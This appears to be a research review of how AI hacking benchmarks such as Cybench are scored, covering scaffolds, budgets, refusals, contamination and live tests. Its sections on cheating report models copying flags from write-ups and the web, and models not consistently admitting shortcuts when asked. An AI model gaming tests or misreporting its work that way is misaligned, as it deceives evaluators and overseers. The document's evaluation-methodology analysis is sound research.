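Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination of scaffolds beats any single one. Four scaffolds together solved 17 tasks, two more than the best one alone. But each scaffold ran once per task, so the combination had four attempts at each task and a single scaffold had only one. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of software. Their better evidence is that the same four scaffolds, working in parallel, solved 19 tasks when they could share findings and 17 when they could not, though a difference of two tasks could easily be luck.

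On tests of ordinary programming, the choice of scaffold can matter far more than the choice among leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls a scaffold a "harness", collects some very large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. On a different programming test, six leading models running in the same standard scaffold scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other.

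*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found the opposite. It ran four models on 58 series of programming requests, first with a simple scaffold and then with three alternatives. No alternative raised any model's success rate, and 67% to 90% of the series had the same outcome as before. The two findings are compatible if a badly matched scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, while replacing a simple one that already works adds little.

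A scaffold can also do part of the hacking. In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude on simulated networks with Incalmo, attack software that handled many of the low-level commands and decisions. By the September system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had replaced Incalmo with an ordinary command line because the models had improved enough to manage without it. Scores from before and after the change may both count as unguided, but the later models had to do more of the work themselves.

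### Limits on spending

Zhang and colleagues limited each run to 15 steps in 2024. More recent tests usually limit tokens or money, and the limits vary widely. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in some tests and 50 million in others.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) studied the effect of money directly in *Beyond Success Rate*. In their main Cybench runs, in the summer of 2026, an agent could spend up to $2.10 on a task. They ran each model three times on each of 39 tasks, for a total of 117 runs per model. The score is the average over those runs, so it is a single-attempt score, not a pass@3. Within each run, the agent could submit three answers, whereas a Cybench agent in 2024 could submit only one.

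Because the agents didn't know their budget, Kassianik and colleagues could use finished runs to work out what the results would have been under a lower limit. They counted a success only if it came before spending passed $0.80.

| Model | Score with $0.80 | Score with $2.10 | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) |
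| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points (10.3 to 29.1) |

With the larger budget, the order stays the same, but GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 36 points to 20. Opus 4.8's score was still rising near the limit, so $2.10 may have been too little to show its full ability.

A dollar limit also favours cheap models, which can do more work before reaching it. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still finding some flags after more than 800 calls. It would have done much worse under a 15-step limit.

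DeepSeek v4 Pro scored only 43.9%, but its limit was $0.75, and each tool use cost roughly ten times as much as with Flash. It averaged 21 tool uses per run. Kassianik and colleagues warn against concluding that Pro could not improve with more money, because it was not tested with a higher limit.

A fixed price is a sensible basis for a buyer comparing models, but it is less suitable for estimating the most a well-funded attacker could achieve. The result will also go out of date whenever prices change.

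Some tests now fix and publish most of these conditions. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. For its 2026 results on the benchmark, Anthropic used the same software for every model, a limit of 300 turns, and three runs in each of two versions, one of which added messages about the remaining turns. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the records to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

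### Missing tasks and changed measures

Anthropic left some of Cybench's 40 tasks out of every result below, so the percentages are based on fewer than 40 tasks. In several cases it gave infrastructure or time constraints as the reason.

| Model | Published | Tasks run | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34 | At least one success | 15 tasks (44%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 39 | At least one success in 30 attempts | 22 tasks (56%) |
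| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 37 | At least one success in 10 attempts | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 39 | Average single attempt | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | Average single attempt | 90% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | Average single attempt | 100% |

The scores rise steadily, but they aren't all directly comparable because the number of attempts differs. Opus 4 scored 56% with 30 attempts at each task, and Opus 4.5 scored 82% with effectively one, so the difference understates the improvement. The number of attempts still mattered in early 2026, when Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% with a single attempt and 100% with 30. Only the 30-attempt score suggests that the model had no tasks left to solve.

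Anthropic has published two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used three different sets of tasks. In the system card, the model solved 15 of 34 tasks (44%), but Anthropic based the accompanying chart of repeated attempts on only 30. In October 2025, the company reported a score of 35.9% for the same model, with ten attempts at each of 37 tasks. If the model never solved the three additional tasks, the original score would fall to 41%. A smaller number of attempts could explain the rest of the drop.

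Even a published score for a fixed number of attempts may change later. When Anthropic released the results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also corrected the scores of three older models, because the grader had marked some successful answers as wrong. Opus 4.5 rose from 82% to 89%, Sonnet 4.6 from 90% to 96% and Opus 4.6 from 93% to 100%.

The correction may not account for all of this, since the set of tasks had also shrunk to 35. If Opus 4.5 had failed every run on the four tasks that Anthropic dropped, leaving them out would have raised its score from 82% to 91% without any change in grading. Mythos Preview's perfect score also covers only the 35 tasks, so on all 40 it might have scored anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.

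### Refusals

A model can also fail a task by refusing to attempt it. Companies train their models to refuse some requests for help with attacks, and many add classifiers, which are separate filters that monitor the exchange and can block it. Refusals were rare in Cybench's original experiments, where only two Claude models refused on ethical grounds, but by the summer of 2026 refusals could determine the whole result.

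Kassianik and colleagues ended a run at the first refusal. Their software detected refusals by checking for replies that used no tools and contained typical phrases of apology or inability, and for notices that the provider had filtered the exchange. A refused run without a correct answer counted as a failure, as did a run in which the agent tried and failed. Readers can approximately separate these two kinds of failure using the published percentages and refusal counts.

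| Model | Runs solved, of 117 | Runs refused | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, one of the lowest results in the study, but it solved every task it didn't refuse. All of GPT-5.5's failures were also refusals. Dropping the refused runs and crediting Sol with 100% would still be wrong, because a model probably doesn't refuse at random. The 11 runs that went ahead may have involved easier tasks, or tasks that looked less like real attacks.

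Sol's ability is clearer from a second set of runs, done after the researchers' account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's customer verification process. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, but Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the changes to verification alone, because the runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed other things in between. Luna's fall suggests that such differences can move a score by several points, but they are very unlikely to explain a 78-point rise in a model that had refused nine runs out of ten.

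Technical faults can lower a score in the same way. MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% in the same study, with six of its 117 runs lost to timeouts and other errors connecting to the provider. Counting these runs as failures makes sense for measuring how well the service works, but it slightly understates the model's ability.

### Testing with safeguards off

Some testers avoid this interference by using models with some or all of their safeguards removed. In February 2025 Anthropic tested both the production version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety measures, to make sure those measures were not affecting the results. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, it monitored refusals and found that they did not reduce performance.

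Some evaluations remove only some of a model's safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in cyber evaluations Anthropic reviewed in 2026, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring of the public versions but kept their safety training. A model tested with "safeguards off" may therefore still refuse requests.

Runs without safeguards are a better measure of what a model can do. A company needs to know this before release to decide how strong the safeguards must be and who should have access. The results also indicate what an attacker might gain by stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. The scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum, because a larger budget or a better scaffold might have raised them.

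Runs with safeguards on are closer to what a customer gets. But Fable 5's 0% is weak evidence that the released product is safe, because Kassianik and colleagues stopped at the first refusal, and a determined attacker would keep trying. To estimate the risk from the product, testers would have to try to defeat the safeguards, then measure how often they succeed and how capable the model still is when they do.

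The product may also differ between users. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and had its classifiers flag suspicious exchanges without blocking them, so that defenders could use the model for security work. For strong models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and many of the riskier uses that also have legitimate purposes. Scores from a partner's account and a public account would then measure different products, even if the underlying model were the same.

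The distinction matters much less for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because a developer can't force people who run the files on their own computers to keep a filter in place. DeepSeek v4 Flash is an open-weight model and refused none of its 117 runs, so its 86% is a reasonable estimate both of what it could do with $2.10 per task and of what anyone could use it to do.

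## What a captured flag does and does not prove

A correct flag proves that the agent obtained it. Concluding that the agent can hack also requires assuming that it got the flag by attacking the puzzle and that such puzzles resemble the systems real attackers break into. Evidence published since 2024 casts some doubt on both assumptions.

### Solutions in the training data

After a contest, organisers and players often publish write-ups that explain how to solve each puzzle, and some include the flag. Developers train language models on text from the web, so the training data of a model built after the contest may include these write-ups. Public benchmarks such as Cybench and the New York University set put more copies of the puzzles and their flags online. The presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data is called contamination.

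Contamination can let a model reproduce a flag from memory, which is no evidence of hacking ability. If the model instead remembers the method and carries it out, the capture shows that it can execute an attack, but perhaps not that it could have discovered one. A model may also have learned a general technique from hundreds of write-ups, as human players do.

Claude 3's uneven results on the New York University puzzles are the best-known hint of contamination. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, it scored 1,500 points on the 2022 final, against a human median of 1,321, and zero on both 2023 rounds. GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern, with 1,000 points on the 2022 final, 500 on the 2022 qualifier and none in 2023. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring nothing on the 2022 puzzles and 300 points on the 2023 qualifier.

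These scores come from very few puzzles. One puzzle can be worth 500 points, so Claude 3 may have solved as few as three. The 2023 final may also have been harder, since the median human score fell to 945. Contamination would produce this result, but the sample is too small to establish that it did.

Zhang and colleagues argued that contamination had little effect on their 2024 results because nearly all the successful runs were on tasks published after the model's training data ended. The one exception they named was GPT-4o's guided success on the login puzzle, which dated from 2022, though the guiding questions were new. They could not make this argument for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest unguided score, because its training data ran to April 2024.

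Dates can't rule out memorization for models with training data from after August 2024. Cybench's newest puzzles are from that year, and its release that August put all 40 online with working solutions, so later training data could include them. This doesn't show that the high scores of 2025 and 2026 come from memory.

One alternative is to compare old puzzles with new ones. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds on 180 of the New York University puzzles and in five live contests. The success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the live ones. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. One of the five contests was SekaiCTF, a source of Cybench's professional-level tasks.

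Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which they kept the puzzles the same but told the agent not to use anything it already knew about them and to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 35 of 360 puzzles, down from 49. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the original success to remembered solutions. That seems too strong, because a model can't forget on request, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

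### Looking up the answer

An agent with internet access can also find a published solution during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents web search, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solved puzzles across the three models. The logs contained 63 cases of copying a flag from an outside source and 8 of following a write-up, so copying could account for the whole gain.

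In a November 2025 article for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, Hamin and Edelman treat looking up answers during a test as a separate problem from contaminated training data. It can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so comparing their dates does not rule it out. They searched CAISI's old test logs and found that models had succeeded by looking up answers in 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Hamin and Edelman describe this figure as a lower bound. All the cases came from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.

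CAISI also saw agents find a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Every model in its analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none of the guesses was right.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report a much larger estimate in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models web search and one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, repeated the experiment with two different instructions against shortcuts, and examined every run.

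| Instruction | Tasks passed | Passes involving a shortcut | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about shortcuts | 210 | 78 | 37.1% |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately | 204 | 30 | 14.7% |
| Shortcuts mean automatic failure | 185 | 11 | 5.9% |

The middle row covers 21 models because one run failed. The shares are far above CAISI's 0.3% partly because the definitions differ. CAISI measured the share of all logs in which the agent succeeded through a copied solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass during which the agent attempted a shortcut, including a web search that named the contest, even if the shortcut didn't produce the answer. They also supplied search tools and, in the first condition, didn't forbid using them for shortcuts.

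The number of passes without a shortcut rose from 132 to 174 under either rule. Some models that had taken shortcuts could evidently solve the same puzzles without them. A copied flag doesn't show whether a model could have solved the puzzle itself, so subtracting these passes from a score may understate what the model can do.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model it examined had attempted shortcuts in flag-finding tests, and that the models did not consistently admit this when asked. Asking a model afterwards whether it took a shortcut is therefore not a reliable check. AISI reviews the records of its runs by hand before it publishes a score.

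### Where 1,056 flags came from

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) traced the origin of the flags recovered by three American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2). The models attempted 240 puzzles from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, the small benchmark CTFTiny and a set of HackTheBox puzzles. All used the same scaffold, with a limit of $3 per attempt. The study excluded 47 of the 1,435 runs as faulty, and the remaining runs recovered 1,056 flags.

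One analysis tool puts an agent's actions in order and labels each with a stage of an attack, from gathering information to exploiting a weakness. It then finds the first real attack on the target, where the flag first appears and where the flag came from. A flag that comes from the target after an attack counts as a genuine solve. If no attack came first, the tool records the flag as exposed. When a flag first appears in the model's reasoning, a person decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

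The published shares and counts give this breakdown:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By executing an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out in reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| From the puzzle's environment, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| From memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| From an outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
| By a leak in the run, a guess or an unclear route | 3 | 0.3% |

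The last four rows, which Milner and colleagues call unsupported, make up 16.2% of the flags. Exposed flags outnumber remembered and looked-up ones by almost nine to one, so badly sealed puzzles appear to be a bigger problem than contamination. But the method can detect the influence of training data only when a model remembers the flag itself. If the model remembers the solution and carries it out, the run counts as an executed attack. Training data therefore influenced at least nine flags, and the true number could be much higher.

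The results also varied widely by benchmark. These are medians across the six models:

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Flags obtained by an executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| HackTheBox set | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, 31.0%, compared with 8.6% for CTFTiny. One of the affected tasks is a cryptography puzzle that took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, the longest time in Cybench. The puzzle exposed its flag directly, so all six models recovered it without carrying out the intended attack. Recovering that flag alone would give a model the longest possible human solving time on Cybench's leaderboard.

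Milner and colleagues describe two cases that suggest faulty set-ups caused some of the shortcuts. In a Cybench web puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target over the network, so it went to the organisers' public files instead and found a write-up containing the flag. In an InterCode-CTF puzzle, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, noted that the puzzle was well known and produced the flag without running anything. If network faults were common, they would have both lowered Cybench's success rate and raised its share of shortcuts.

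Counting only executed attacks would lower each of the six models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The scores were close enough that even these similar reductions would change the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. This standard is too strict, since it also removes the 115 flags that models worked out legitimately. On an easy puzzle, reading the code may be enough to find the flag.

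Deleting a few bad puzzles would not stop models from getting flags without executing an attack. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the 240 puzzles. In 40.3% of those 196, some models executed an attack and others got the flag another way. Only five puzzles exposed the flag to all six models.

There is also no simple way to spot the shortcuts. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that searches for suspicious words in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command may be careful analysis in one puzzle and a lucky find in another.

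The full method uses two language models as judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and the latter was also one of the models tested. Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the exposed flags. These rates are high enough to trust the overall results, but the verdict on any one run is less reliable, and on trivial puzzles even a person can't always tell an attack from a shortcut.

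### Rewritten and private puzzles

Testers can make memorization less useful by changing a puzzle while leaving its solution intact. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this for puzzles written in Python. They took 14 puzzles from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench, produced 23 rewritten versions of each, and checked that the original solution still worked. They then ran nine models, some at two reasoning settings, five times on each version.

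| Change to the puzzle's code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with new names | 55.7% |
| Scrambled and compressed code | 28.4% |

If a model had recognised the puzzles by the names in their code, its score should have dropped sharply after the renaming, but it did not. A model could still have recognised a puzzle from its task description and recited the flag, since renaming changes neither. The scrambled versions mostly rule this out, because a model that knew the flags would not have needed to read the code and would have kept its high score.

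Agents scored lower on heavily rewritten puzzles mainly because those puzzles took more work. In 97.9% of failures the agent ran out of its 200,000 tokens, while repeated wrong answers caused only 1.1%. Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that models could already solve reliably, most of them at school level. The result is fairly good evidence that agents weren't relying on memorised flags for easy puzzles, but it doesn't extend to Cybench's hard ones.

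Private puzzles are a more direct remedy, because nobody can look up a solution that was never published. AISI keeps some, and CAISI has added private tasks to its version of a benchmark of known software flaws. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, outsiders can't run these tests themselves. They must trust the tester's account of how hard the puzzles are and whether the set-up exposes any flags.

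### Live competitions

New contests avoid much of this trade-off because their puzzles are secret until the start and public afterwards. They also provide human scores for comparison. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online contests between January and August 2025, so there is no shortage. To avoid filling the scoreboard with AI teams, their system enters all its agents through one account and submits only the first correct flag for each puzzle. It records each agent's results separately.

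Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Two were defence contests, in which college teams protect networks while the organisers' hackers attack them.

| Competition | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC qualifier, February | Defence | 10th of 28 teams |
| picoCTF, March | School-level puzzles | 32 of 41 solved, 297th of 10,460 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human, March | Puzzles | 19 of 20 solved, 30th of 161 |
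| Western Regional CCDC final, March | Defence | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Very hard puzzles | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Very hard puzzles | None solved |
| Airbnb, June | Puzzles for technology companies | 15 of 30 solved, 39th of about 180 |

Claude's placing in the HackTheBox contest depended partly on when it started, because the contest rewarded speed. A researcher who was moving into a new apartment started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that, had it started on time, Claude would have finished 22nd instead of 30th, and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams. It would have solved the same number of puzzles.

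A team's placing also depends on how many copies of a model it runs. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude on different puzzles at once, which helped it keep pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. At the Airbnb contest, Claude was in 4th place after solving 13 puzzles in the first hour, but it solved only two more in the next two days, so its early speed was a poor predictor of how it would do on the harder puzzles.

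The number and difficulty of the puzzles solved are better evidence of ability than the placing. Claude's score of zero at PlaidCTF is weaker evidence of low ability than it appears, because about 70% of the teams also solved nothing. By late 2025, GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events. GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers to those puzzles, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation for the rise in benchmark scores. Progress over time is harder to track with live contests, because the puzzles and opponents change at every event.

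### Agents and professionals on a live network

These remedies deal with how an agent gets a flag, but they don't show whether solving puzzles prepares it for real systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) tested this on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

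The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model directs a changing group of helpers. ARTEMIS also checks findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined models from three companies. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

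Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity:

$$S = \sum_i (T_i + W_i)$$

The severity points $W$ range from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The difficulty points $T$ depend on how hard the flaw was to detect, $D$, and how hard it was to exploit, $E$:

$$T = \begin{cases} D + E & \text{if the tester exploited the flaw} \\ D - 0.2E & \text{if the tester only confirmed it} \end{cases}$$

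If $D$ and $E$ are both 5, for instance, a working attack earns 10 difficulty points and a confirmation earns 4. Penetration testers normally look for the easiest ways in first, but Lin and colleagues gave more credit for difficult attacks because they wanted to measure skill.

The best human scored 111.4, and the other nine scored between 25.4 and 90.0. These are the agents that submitted findings, with their place among all 15 entrants:

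| Agent | Place | Score | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11th | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 23.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15th | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still exploring the network.

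False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. Judging from the percentages, 14 of their 41 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately. Somebody has to spend time checking each false alarm, and a flag-based test never measures that time because it just marks a wrong flag as incorrect.

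Lin and colleagues put the cost of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came 7th, and the version that came 2nd cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it. ARTEMIS could still be good value, particularly as model prices fall.

In the same study, two scaffolds running the same model had similar CTF scores but very different scores on the university network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% on Cybench and CyAgent, which was built for Cybench, scored 45.9%, a difference of about one task. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent scored 19.4. Cybench barely distinguished the scaffolds because its puzzles don't require an agent to keep track of thousands of machines for ten hours.

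In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that professionals had found and it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, and the researchers concluded that it had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them. A CTF puzzle makes noticing easier, because the solver already knows that a weakness exists.

The comparison is limited because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests take one to two weeks. With ten people and one network, the exact ranking could easily have been different. The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

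### Are the puzzles too hard or too easy?

Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF puzzles. Criminals want money rather than a challenge, and flaws that have been public for years still let them into many companies. If that is right, a low score would be poor evidence of safety, because an agent could fail every hard cryptography puzzle in Cybench and still be useful to a criminal.

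The opposite objection is that puzzles leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. Lin and colleagues point out that most breaches involve attackers who reuse stolen passwords, deceive employees or combine several small configuration mistakes. A puzzle normally tests one skill on one small target, with few distractions and no defender trying to detect the intruder. Sanabria agrees and adds that benchmarks often omit the cost of an attack, which may deter a criminal even when the attack is technically possible.

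Both objections can be true because they concern different kinds of difficulty. A puzzle may require a mathematical insight that no network intruder would need, yet demand none of the patience and judgement required to cross a large network unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues accept that a puzzle typically isolates a single skill, but maintain that carefully chosen puzzles are effective proxies for real hacking. Some Cybench tasks contain flaws from real software, which supports their claim for exploiting known kinds of weakness. The university results suggest that puzzles are a much weaker proxy for finding a way through a large network.

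Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, add the long chains of steps that puzzles lack, but defenders are harder to add. Even on the university's real network, the staff allowed agent activity they would normally have stopped, so the study could not measure how far an agent would get before defenders shut it out.

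## How unguided scores rose and public tables fell behind

In August 2024 the best model found 7 of Cybench's 40 flags without guidance. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found the flag on every attempt at each of the 35 tasks Anthropic ran. Someone relying on public tables could have missed much of this rise, since one tracker still showed a top score of 55% that month.

### The record on Cybench

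The first recorded score is 17.5%, which Zhang and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one attempt per task and 15 steps per attempt. Three months later, the best published score had doubled to 35%. It came from a joint report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI safety, which tested a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI ran four models ten times on each of the 40 tasks, allowed 100 messages per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded.

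The success rates that US AISI published for each task add up only if two older models, o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tied at 35%, with 14 tasks each. The newer Claude scored 32.5%. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 17.5% in August, so the first doubling of the record did not require a new model.

The average over single attempts helps to separate the causes. In US AISI's test, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25.3% of the tasks on an average attempt. The first 8 points of the rise must therefore come from longer runs, a different scaffold, repairs to some faulty tasks and luck, and the other 10 come from allowing ten attempts. o1-preview's single-attempt score rose more, from 10% to 25.8%. US AISI also found that limiting its agents to 15 steps lowered every model's score significantly.

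The next record did come from a new model, OpenAI's o1. On 18 December 2024 the two institutes released *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, in which o1 scored 45% under the same ten-attempt rule. It solved every task that any of the four comparison models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did. One of these had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, and o1 solved it on all ten attempts. The accompanying technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) puts o1's single-attempt average at 34.5%. The version the institutes tested had trouble using its tools, so the finished model may have been somewhat better. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run again for comparison, scored 35% this time.

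The later entries are Anthropic's tests of its own models.

| Published | Tester | Model | Tasks | Best of ten attempts | Average single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | – | 17.5% (one run) |
| November 2024 | US AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 35% | 25.3% |
| December 2024 | US AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 40 | 35% | 29.8% |
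| December 2024 | US AISI | o1 | 40 | 45% | 34.5% |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 76.5% | 60% (39 tasks, published in November) |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | – | 82% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% | 100% |

People usually quote the record as 17.5%, 35%, 45%, 82% and 100%, but this series switches from single attempts to ten attempts and back, which hides some of the progress in 2025. The rise from 45% to 82% is only 37 points because it compares a score from ten attempts with a score from one. On single attempts, the score rose from 34.5% to 82%, more than 47 points in eleven months.

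The last three rows are Anthropic's figures for its own products, but outsiders have also measured scores near the top. Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 94% on single attempts. GPT-5.5 is a different company's model, so this result doesn't directly confirm Anthropic's numbers, but it makes scores above 90% quite believable.

### How much one task matters

Anthropic's 82% score for Opus 4.5 is an average over repeated runs of 39 tasks, so a task that the model solved half the time counts as half a task. The score therefore need not match a whole number of tasks. On 40 tasks, 82% would be 32.8 tasks. On 39 it is almost exactly 32, but this is a coincidence and doesn't mean that the model solved 32 tasks and failed 7, since it may have solved some of them only part of the time.

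The missing task makes little difference here. Opus 4.5 would have scored 80% on all 40 tasks if it had always failed that one, and about 82.5% if it had always solved it.

A larger uncertainty comes from the choice of puzzles. Another 40 professional puzzles of the same general kind would have given a somewhat different score. US AISI estimates this uncertainty with the standard error, which it calculates by dividing the spread of results across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. When each task is simply solved or unsolved, this becomes

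$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N-1}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $N$ the number of tasks. For o1's 45% on 40 tasks the formula gives 8.0 points, the figure US AISI published. For 82% on 39 tasks it gives 6.2 points. A conventional 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so Opus 4.5's score on similar puzzles could plausibly lie anywhere from 70% to 94%.

Six points is an upper limit for Opus 4.5, because tasks that a model solves on only some runs reduce the spread. For o1's single-attempt average of 34.5%, the formula gives 7.6 points, but the published error is 7.1.

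The two US AISI reports show how easily the ranking of similar models can change. In November, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one task behind the original. In December, it was one task ahead, at 35% against 32.5%, although neither model had changed. Someone who read only the first report could have concluded that Anthropic's upgrade had made Claude worse at hacking, and someone who read only the second could have concluded the opposite.

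Comparisons between models that took the same test are more reliable than the standard errors suggest, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. The error bars of o1 (45%, plus or minus 8.0) and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35%, plus or minus 7.6) overlap, but o1 solved every task Claude solved and four more. If the two were equally able, and each of those four tasks could have gone either way, the chance of all four going to o1 would be one in sixteen. That is decent evidence that o1 is better, though well short of proof. The 22-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, between eight and nine tasks, is much harder to attribute to luck.

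### The 2025 forecasting survey

At the end of 2024, there was much debate about whether AI progress was slowing down. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025) ran a survey to record predictions. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. One question was what the best score on Cybench would be by 31 December 2025.

The rules for that question are unusually careful. A matching prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, reproduces them:

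- The score had to cover the original 40 tasks, so that later changes to the benchmark could not affect the result.
- A system could have up to ten attempts per task. Human teams can usually submit several answers, but often face waiting periods or penalties, and the organisers judged ten to be a fair equivalent.
- It could not use more computing than the wages of a human doing the same task would buy. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used for a professional, a ten-minute puzzle would allow $10, or $1 for each of ten attempts.
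- It could use any scaffold or tools, but not internet access if the human teams had none.
- If there was evidence that contaminated training data had substantially raised a score, the organisers would adjust or disqualify it.

Respondents were told that the best score so far was 35%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, or about 25 tasks. The actual score was 82%.

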